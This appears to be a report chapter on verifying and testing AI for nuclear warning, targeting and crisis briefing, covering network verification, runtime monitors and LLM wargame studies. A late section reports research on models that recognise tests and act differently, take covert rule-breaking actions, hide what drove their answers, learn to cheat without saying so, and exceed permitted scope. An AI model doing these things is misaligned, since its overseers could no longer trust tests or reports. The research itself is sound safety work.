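A verification program takes a network with frozen weights, a region of inputs and a rule that the output must obey. It returns "proved" if it shows that no input in the region can break the rule. If it finds an input that does, it returns "refuted" with that input as a counterexample. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise to decide.

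As an invented example, a tiny network reads the strength of a radar signal, *r*, and an infrared signal, *i*, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units:

*a* = max(0, *i* − *r*)

*b* = max(0, *r* + *i* − 1)

The network computes a score, *s* = *a* + 2*b*, and reports an attack when *s* is above 1.3. If both signals are at full strength, *s* is 2. The rule to prove is that the network never reports an attack on infrared alone. Suppose radar noise gives values of *r* up to 0.2. The program then has to show that *s* is at most 1.3 for every *r* from 0 to 0.2 and every *i* from 0 to 1.

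The program first propagates bounds through the network. Within the region, *i* − *r* is at most 1, so *a* is at most 1. *r* + *i* − 1 is at most 0.2, so *b* is at most 0.2. The score is therefore at most 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. This doesn't prove the rule, but it doesn't refute it either, because no single input gives both maximums. *a* reaches 1 only when *r* is 0, and *b* reaches 0.2 only when *r* is 0.2. If the program stopped here, it would have to return "unknown".

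It can go further by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each unit is above zero:

- If both are, *s* = (*i* − *r*) + 2(*r* + *i* − 1) = 3*i* + *r* − 2, which is at most 1.2.
- If only *a* is, *s* = *i* − *r*, which is at most 1.
- If only *b* is, *i* can be no greater than *r*, yet the two must add up to more than 1. That can't happen when *r* is at most 0.2.
- If neither is, *s* is 0.

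The score never exceeds 1.2, so the rule is proved. If retraining changed the 2 in the score to a 3, then *r* = 0.2 and *i* = 1 would give a score of 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, which refutes the rule. Only about one point in 320 in the region would break it, so 100 random tests would miss the fault about 73% of the time.

Each unit doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with *n* units could need 2ⁿ cases. Modern programs use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splitting. If *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then max(0, *z*) is never above the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). A program that uses these lines keeps track of the *r* that *a* and *b* share. In the original example, this lowers the bound from 1.4 to 1.33, which is still not enough to avoid splitting.

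### Collision avoidance and the verification competitions

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had a table of correct advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes, which they worried was too much memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

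In the worst case, 300 units would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that splits a unit into cases only when it can't settle the problem otherwise. After the method split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often fixed all the rest. One of the paper's ten properties was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

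Another property was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar encounters. The program found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The rule was wrong, even though the problem was well understood and had only five inputs.

Proofs are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 cases from the ACAS Xu networks, many of them in a few seconds. Each program had 116 seconds per case. The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

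| Network | Parameters | What the program had to show | Time per case | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turning advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 settled (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 settled (418 proved, 662 refuted) |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 settled (139 proved, 39 refuted) |
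| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, with each pixel changing by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 proved, leaving out one disputed result |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't alter the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 proved |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The best programs proved all the cases for a network of 138 million parameters but struggled with transformers a thousandth of that size, whose internal operations are harder to bound. One program, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer cases. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong on other benchmarks.

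*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a competition with eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 programs and 24 main benchmarks. The best programs in both years combined linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main cases, or about 94%. Researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so this figure doesn't show what share of all networks the program could verify.

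Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another network labelled 57% correctly, and the tool could prove the same for 35% with changes of up to 8/255 (about 3%). A warning classifier that lost this much accuracy would be useless, although radar tracks may be easier to classify than photographs.

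The verification programs also have bugs. Eight of the 13 had at least one answer marked wrong or without a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of its code. Vibecheck had no wrong answers on the main benchmarks, but under the Pentagon's new software rules, its code would count as unverified until someone had checked it. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Certifiers could ask for a safety margin, such as a proof that a score stays below 1.29 when the limit is 1.3, and could run two unrelated verification programs. The competition's organisers eventually want programs to output their proofs, which a much simpler program could then check.

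### The obstacle of specification

Faster computers and better bounds will allow proofs about larger networks. The harder problem for missile warning is specifying the rule that a network should be proved to follow, and these advances won't solve it.

*Robustness* is easy to state. If *x* is a sensor reading and *f*(*x*) is the network's label for it, the network is robust at *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every reading *x*′ that differs from *x* by no more than *ε* in any value. Proving this shows only that the network is consistent near *x*. If the network wrongly labels a cloud as a missile, the proof shows that it would make the same mistake about every very similar cloud. The region a proof covers can also be tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

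A robustness proof would still help the missile-warning classifier a little, because it would show that an enemy couldn't hide a particular recorded missile by changing each reading slightly. But an enemy can also change the number of missiles, the decoys and the flight path, and those changes are far larger than any *ε* that current programs can handle.

Certifiers really want to know that the classifier reports an attack if and only if there is one. But nobody can write "there is an attack" as a condition on sensor readings. If they could, they could program that condition directly and wouldn't need a network. ACAS Xu was unusual because its designers already had a table of correct answers. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's civil nuclear regulator, notes that AI applications generally lack a specification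 of expected behaviour, which makes their hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can achieve.

Language models face both obstacles. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model might have to try every input, unless a compact rule, such as a fixed grammar, describes the inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main proof methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that developers will be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Proofs about larger models wouldn't solve the main problem for the briefing tool, because nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary.

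A small network that screens the tool's inputs is a more realistic target for proof. The competition's sentence filters label requests, such as questions to a medical chatbot, after another model has turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Programs settled all 1,080 cases, but 61% of the results were refutations. Some of these may be harmless, because the regions tested around the reworded sentences can include lists of numbers that no real sentence produces. The model that produces the numbers remains unproved.

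### Rules that a warning network could obey

Some narrower rules for nuclear command and control can be stated exactly. One, which the tiny network had to obey, is that infrared alone must never produce a warning. For a network that reads both sensors, this rule would address the worry that training might teach it to ignore the radar. Proving that a large network obeys the rule would be difficult because the rule covers every possible infrared picture.

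Another candidate is *monotonicity*, which would require, for example, that a stronger radar return never lower the score. The tiny network breaks this rule, because when *i* is 0.5, raising *r* from 0 to 0.2 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3. The competition's new format for writing rules can compare two inputs or two networks, and in one new set of 50 monotonicity cases for ACAS Xu, four programs refuted all 50. After retraining, certifiers could use the same format to check whether the new classifier gives a missile a much lower score than the old one did anywhere in a stated region.

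Another rule is that the system must never raise the alert level because a sensor has stopped reporting. A few lines of ordinary code can keep the alert level from rising until the data returns, and verifiers can read those lines instead of proving that a network obeys the rule. Ordinary code can also enforce the infrared rule by requiring a minimum radar signal before it passes on a warning. Proofs about the network itself are most useful for robustness and monotonicity, which are harder to enforce from outside.

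The rule about missing data could be dangerous if a real attack began with the destruction of a radar, because the system would then hold its alert level down as the missiles arrived. A better rule would never count missing data as evidence of an attack, but would require the system to tell officers at once which sensor had stopped and let the remaining sensors raise the alert.

### Fixed limits around an unproved network

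A *runtime monitor* is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks a component in operation and blocks or replaces its output when it crosses set limits. In an aircraft, a learned autopilot might fly while a short program checks speed, height and angle. If the aircraft nears a limit, the monitor hands control to a conventional autopilot. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor, the switch and the conventional autopilot. For civil nuclear sites, Adelard similarly recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component.

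For the missile-warning classifier, engineers could write two rules by hand. A strict rule would respond only to unmistakable attacks, and a loose rule to almost anything that might be one, including everything that triggers the strict rule. The system would always report an attack when the strict rule was met and never report one when the loose rule wasn't. It would use the network's score only for cases in between. With invented error rates, the results would be:

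| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule alone | 0.01% | 5% |
| Loose rule alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both rules, with a perfect network | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Both rules, with the worst possible network | 1% | 5% |

These limits hold whatever the network does, even if someone has planted a backdoor in it or its errors are correlated with the rules' errors, because the network has no influence outside the middle band. However, the worst case combines the worst feature of each rule, and engineers can measure the strict rule's missed attacks only in simulation. A narrower middle band would improve the guarantee but reduce what the network can contribute.

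Fixed limits suit the targeting planner better, because checking a route is much easier than finding one. Ordinary code can confirm that a bomber has enough fuel, that two aircraft won't be in the same place at once, and that every target is on a list officers have approved. If a plan fails a check, the planner can generate another or staff can plan the mission by hand. These checks can't establish whether an approved target is a wise choice.

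For the briefing tool, a program could require each sentence to cite a passage in the source reports and could check that names, numbers and quotations match. It could also block anything that looked like a launch code or an order. None of these checks would catch a summary that left out a scheduled exercise. A fixed rule could address that fault by attaching the official list of foreign exercises to every briefing, whatever the model wrote, but people would have to think of each such addition beforehand.

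### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether an input resembles the training data. In a simple version, engineers record the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of a feature, such as the brightness of a plume. For each new reading *z*, the detector calculates |*z* − *μ*| / *σ* and raises a flag if the result is above a threshold such as 4. Practical detectors combine many features, often values from inside the network. The network's own confidence score is a poor substitute, because it can be extreme even for an input unlike anything in the training data.

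A detector that flags unfamiliar readings might have flagged the Moon's radar echoes at Thule in 1960. Engineers can measure how often it flags routine readings and set the threshold to keep that rate low, but they can't measure what share of all unfamiliar events it would catch, because they can't collect a representative sample of events nobody has thought of.

The larger problem for the missile-warning classifier is that a nuclear attack would itself be unfamiliar. A system that discarded unfamiliar inputs might discard the attack, and one that treated them as hostile would repeat the mistake at Thule. The flag is useful only for telling officers to distrust the score and look at each sensor's data. The problem is easier to handle with the targeting planner, because staff who see that a request is unlike the planner's training examples can usually take longer over the plan.

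*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that attaches a guarantee to a model's uncertainty. The system gives a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set might contain "missile", "harmless" or both. Suppose developers set aside 999 labelled examples that the network didn't train on. They score each example by how badly its true label fits the network's output, sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as a limit. For a new case, the system includes every label that scores no higher than the limit. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order. The set therefore contains the true label at least 99% of the time, however bad the network is. A bad network gives "missile or harmless" more often, which correctly shows its uncertainty but is less useful.

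The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the new case and the 999 examples are equally likely to have arrived in any order. An enemy who designs an attack to fool the classifier breaks this assumption, and so does a war that looks different from the examples. The 99% is also an average over all cases. If nearly every alert is harmless, a system that never included "missile" would meet the target and miss every attack. Developers could set a separate limit for missiles, but they would have only simulated examples of nuclear attacks, so the guarantee would cover only similar simulated attacks. A guarantee of one error in a million would need at least 999,999 examples.

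Two programs in the 2026 competition use conformal methods for networks that are too large for their other techniques, and Ladner and colleagues list the resulting guarantees as only probabilistic. These methods would be more useful to the targeting planner than to the briefing tool. The planner could learn from thousands of ordinary flights and give a range for fuel use that contains the true figure 99% of the time, though that rate might no longer hold if combat changed how crews fly. The methods offer the briefing tool little, because somebody would first have to score how wrong each past summary was, and there are few past crises to draw on.

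### Stronglinks and the missing safe state

Warhead designers also had to deal with components that they couldn't prove safe. The wires and electronics between a crew and a weapon might do almost anything in a crash. The designers therefore made the stronglink open only when it receives a specific pattern, which in some devices consists of 24 events of two kinds. A random pattern of that length would match about once in 17 million tries. The pattern only has to be unlike anything that lightning or a short circuit could produce, so it isn't kept secret. As long as nothing along the way stores the pattern, designers have to prove the safety of only the device that generates it and the stronglink that receives it, not the wiring between them. A runtime monitor similarly reduces how much designers have to prove.

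Designers also choose test signals that could never be mistaken for the real pattern. Warning systems could do the same with little effort. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm, every exercise message could carry a mark that live software always rejects, and verifiers could prove that the software follows this rule by reading a few lines of code. The rule would protect the missile-warning classifier from a false input that it could not detect, however accurate it became.

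The comparison no longer holds when something fails. If a weaklink breaks in a fire, the military loses the use of one weapon, but that weapon cannot detonate. The heat itself breaks the weaklink, so the result doesn't depend on software detecting the fire. Engineers call a condition like this a *safe state*. A stopped train is in one, and a reactor is close to one when its control rods drop, although it still needs cooling.

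A warning system has no output that is always safe, because a false alarm and a failure to report an attack are both dangerous. The failure to report is harder to notice, since the system is also silent when there is no attack. The system could report that its result is uncertain, which is better than either error, but officers would then have to judge the raw data in a few minutes. An enemy could also cause this by jamming a sensor, and during a crisis officers might take the loss of a sensor as a sign that an attack had begun. The Soviet Perimeter system similarly treated a loss of contact with the General Staff as one of its conditions for passing on launch authority.

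The lack of a safe state depends partly on policy. If a country planned to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before retaliating, a silent warning system would be less dangerous, because submarines at sea could still respond later. Britain and France are nearer to this position than the United States. Even under such a policy, people and command centres would lose the chance to take shelter or disperse if the system missed an attack. Engineers who build a monitor for the American system can't assume this policy, so their fallback has to keep working. At a minimum, it would show each sensor's data, the result of the older hand-written rules and a clear notice that the classifier was out of use.

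The other two components can fail more safely. If the targeting planner stops, no new plan enters the aircraft, and crews can use plans that staff have already checked. If the briefing tool stops, advisers can read the original reports. This would take longer, which could matter a great deal during an attack warning, but a missing briefing wouldn't mislead them about another country's actions.

### Interpretability as evidence

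Interpretability could help researchers determine whether a network gets the right answer for the right reason, which is hard to establish with tests or monitors. To find out whether a classifier relies on the smooth noise of simulated recordings, researchers could look for an internal value that rises and falls with the smoothness, then change that value without changing the input. If the missile score dropped, they would have good evidence that the classifier relied on a feature that real missiles lack, and developers could fix the fault before the first real launch exposed it.

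Showing that a network contains nothing harmful is much harder. Researchers may find a sensible mechanism that explains most of the score and still miss another that matters only for rare inputs. Findings also tend to come from particular examples, and the mechanism may work differently on others. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. That would bring interpretability closer to formal proof, but a certified finding still wouldn't cover inputs outside that neighbourhood.

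As of late 2026, interpretability can find some faults and support some explanations, but there is no accepted way to use it to certify a whole network. The audits and backdoor scans that have worked on language models show that giving investigators the weights is worthwhile. A clean result would show only that the investigators found nothing with the tools they used.

The missile-warning classifier stands to gain the most because it could be small and researchers would know from physics which features to look for, such as acceleration and plume temperature. For the targeting planner, they could check whether a recommendation depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which staff listed the targets, though reordering the list and rerunning the planner would be a simpler test. For the briefing tool, they might find out whether the model had encoded a report about an exercise but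 left it out of the briefing. An analyst could also spot that omission by reading the original reports.

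## Testing language models that would advise in a crisis

Formal proof and interpretability can't yet establish much about the language-model briefing tool, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. In several experiments, language models decided what a country should do in a crisis, and some chose nuclear weapons in nearly every run. Those rates are weak evidence of how a real briefing tool would behave. But the experiments also show that a model's advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis.

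### Why advice is harder to test than a warning

A language model could brief a president's advisers, draft options for a military commander, or play an adversary in a planning exercise. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

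The missile-warning classifier only has to decide whether a track is a missile, so testers who know what each recording shows can count its mistakes. A language model's briefing can contain a false statement, omit a vital fact, or get every fact right and still mislead. For recommendations, there may be no agreed right answer, because experts disagree about what a president should do in a crisis. The output also depends on how the officer words the request. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can update it after the tests.

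Even the same question can get different answers. A language model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the software usually picks one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(*z* / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time when *T* is 1, about 88% when *T* is 0.5, and almost always when *T* is 0.01. One different token early in the answer, such as "however" instead of "therefore", can lead to a different recommendation. A low temperature makes the answer more repeatable but not more likely to be right.

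### Simulated countries and simulated leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models that are now old. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

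None of the models showed a significant fall in its average score over the 14 days, and in some runs the score rose by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 took about one per simulation in the neutral scenario, or 0.2% of its actions. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

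Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ran ten simulations for each setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

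The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covered only one model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that disarmed every day would have scored very well. The result also suggests a risk, because if fewer than 50 added words can more than halve the score, other words that an officer adds without much thought might raise it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The 21 games ran for 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

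Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but a game could count towards that figure even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon. He gave each option a value, hidden from the models, and counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. A limited nuclear strike has a value of 450, but a threat to destroy major cities has a value of 850, and a final warning 950. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step, and a random "accident" built into the game raised it to full nuclear war.

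Other results don't depend on this threshold. The models never used any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a deadline, where its median peak was 900, than in games without one, where it was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward). The deadline games also had more frightening stories, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

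Payne measured how consistently each model did what it had announced. Claude did so on 72% of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75% and Gemini on 50%. These rates don't show whether a model would make the same choice if the game were played again, and 21 games across seven scenarios are too few to tell.

### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on repeatability. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

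In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even a model that gave its usual answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would give it in all five runs only about 43% of the time (0.845⁵). An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that another run might contradict it.

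The researchers also calculated a standard measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement on escalation was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.78, and lowest for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 0.46. But Gemini also chose nuclear use more often than any other model (1.9%), so a model that gives repeatable answers isn't necessarily cautious.

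The choice of country mattered more than the added sentences. Across all models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This gap could be a bias in the models or a fair reflection of different nuclear doctrines, and the study can't distinguish the two. The uncertainty matters most when a model plays an adversary, because planners might mistake a bias in the model for a fact about the country.

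Language models also give inconsistent free-form advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) asked five models for written recommendations and compared their meaning rather than their wording. All five models were much more inconsistent than rephrasing alone would explain. They were more consistent when asked about a specific incident, probably because fewer responses were reasonable. Staff might therefore get more consistent answers by asking narrow questions than by making a general request for options.

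Language can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless rival, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. (With no launches in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.) Telling the model to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English.

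### From the game to the command post

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a country that nobody can retaliate against | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Reached the 450 threshold in every game |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Reached the 450 threshold in 17% of games |
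| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a real nuclear-armed country | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers measured different things. Still, no single figure from such a test can be *the* rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons.

Some of the tests also encouraged escalation. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Touchent made a launch the winning move, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and left civilians out of the prompt. He presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. This let him compare all nine models, but it also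 removed refusals that a real officer might encounter.

Multiple-choice tests distort advice in a different way, by limiting the answers a model can give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 19% of answers. The alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to them, as a human adviser might.

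All these experiments used general-purpose models. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave better or worse. Developers have also released newer models, and the results may not apply to them.

Evidence comparing the models with humans is also limited. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China conflict. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the team's decision directly. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now out of date. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers, so nobody knows whether officers would answer more than 43% of the same prompts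 consistently.

These objections don't undermine the case against relying on a single answer. A tester can see that a model's answers contradict each other without consulting an expert or knowing the right answer, and researchers have found such contradictions in several generations of models, in both multiple-choice and written answers. Lowering the temperature would reduce random variation, but a change of wording or language could still change the answer. GPT-5.2's results also show that restraint in one kind of scenario is poor evidence of restraint in another. However, the experiments don't show that a deployed model would push a president towards nuclear war.

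The tests also leave out summarising reports, which is probably the job a briefing tool would do most often. None measured how often a model omits a fact that would change a leader's decision, such as a scheduled exercise.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results are weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always gives safe advice in them, but gives dangerous advice in 10% of the cases it takes to be real. Testers would see dangerous advice in only 1% of trials. Running more trials would make the estimate of 1% more precise, but no closer to the true figure of 10%.

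Crisis scenarios used in tests are easy to recognise as artificial. In Touchent's, for example, two countries called Alpha and Beta fight over a fictional resource called "oranium". A model might act more cautiously than in real use if it recognises a safety test, or more aggressively if the scenario looks like a game. Wargame results could therefore understate or overstate how aggressive the model would be in real use.

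*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training may therefore have improved the model's behaviour less than the drop suggests.

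Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes how the model was tested, reported a similar problem. In an automated audit, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model behaved worse in some cases.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help testers notice such problems. In Touchent's English runs with the winning country, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning didn't. A reviewer who saw only the reasoning could have made a fair guess at the decision. But Touchent chose the list of terms after reading the results, and the correlation doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint.

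A model's written reasoning can also leave out what affected its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. Reviewers should therefore investigate suspicious reasoning, without assuming that advice is sound because the reasoning behind it looks innocent.

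In 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their testers had permitted. A programme that tests language models for crisis advice therefore also has to limit what the models can access.

### What an adequate test programme would need

Testers would first need a fixed version of the whole system, including its instructions, documents and tools. A government can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and could ask a commercial supplier for a copy to keep as well. As with the classifier, each update would need new tests. Much of this is practical, because software can collect and score nearly all of the roughly 48,000 answers the nuclear benchmark needs from each model.

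The scenarios would have to stay secret. Jensen and colleagues published theirs, which lets others check the work, but future models may train on them and score well on them without improving in general. Their method would still work with new scenarios that nobody outside the test team had seen. To make tests harder for a model to recognise, the team could mix invented reports into the routine material that a tool summarises, as long as none of the output reached officers on duty.

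Testers can already measure consistency by repeating each prompt, rewording it, reordering the options and recording how often the advice changes. They can't yet say how much inconsistency is acceptable, because nobody has set a limit. Staff could also run a tool several times during a crisis and see every answer. That would reveal some of the uncertainty, but reading the answers would take time, and they could all match and still be wrong.

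To check a briefing tool's summaries, testers could plant one vital fact in each of 300 invented sets of reports. If the tool included the fact every time, they could claim with 95% confidence that it omits such facts less than 1% of the time, at least in similar reports. This test would be more useful than another wargame, and it would have a clear right answer.

A tool that gives probabilities also needs to be *calibrated*, which means that events it rates as 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. One way to score forecasts is to average

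(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Testers could use recent missile tests or troop movements that the model had not seen in training. They would have no outcomes from nuclear attacks, so good calibration on ordinary events would not show that the tool could judge whether an attack was coming. Payne's games included forecasts, but the models were predicting one another rather than human leaders.

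There are almost no expert baselines against which to compare a model's advice. To create one, testers would need serving officers and experienced advisers to answer the same questions as the model, and to answer some questions twice, so that both the advice and its consistency could be compared. This would be slow and expensive, and the experts would disagree with each other, but a model's inconsistency would look less serious if the experts were similarly inconsistent.

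Other military tests cover narrower questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) measures accuracy and refusals in 21 commercial models, using 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) has 136 tactical scenarios from conflicts since the Second World War, and its results suggest that real-world limits on computing can make a model's tactical decisions much worse. A certifier could use such tests to reject a model that gets the law wrong or fails on military hardware. To approve a model for use during an attack warning, the certifier would also need to compare a fixed version of the system with officers on secret nuclear scenarios, and no public test provides those results.

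## Counting on a human to catch the error

Officials usually answer doubts about AI in nuclear command by promising that a person will stay in control. A good human check could make up for software that nobody can fully test. If officers reliably reject a classifier's false alarms, more of them are tolerable. But the officers are then a safeguard like any other, and a certifier would want to know what they must do and how often they fail to do it.

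### What the United States has promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, contains the main American commitment, which is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the commitment covers warnings and briefings as well as launches. But the review doesn't define which actions are critical, or what the human must be able to see, check or stop, so an officer who glanced at the classifier's score and forwarded it might count as the human in the loop.

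The Biden administration put nearly the same words into its AI rules. A framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. In June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 also rescinds the old memorandum's associated guidance, which presumably includes the framework. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) quotes a demand for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but its description of the new policy's four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) includes no rule on nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 also orders a new governance policy for AI in national security,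 which could restore the prohibition.

A president can change the posture review just as easily. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported in August that new nuclear guidance was coming, and it is unclear whether the sentence about humans will remain.

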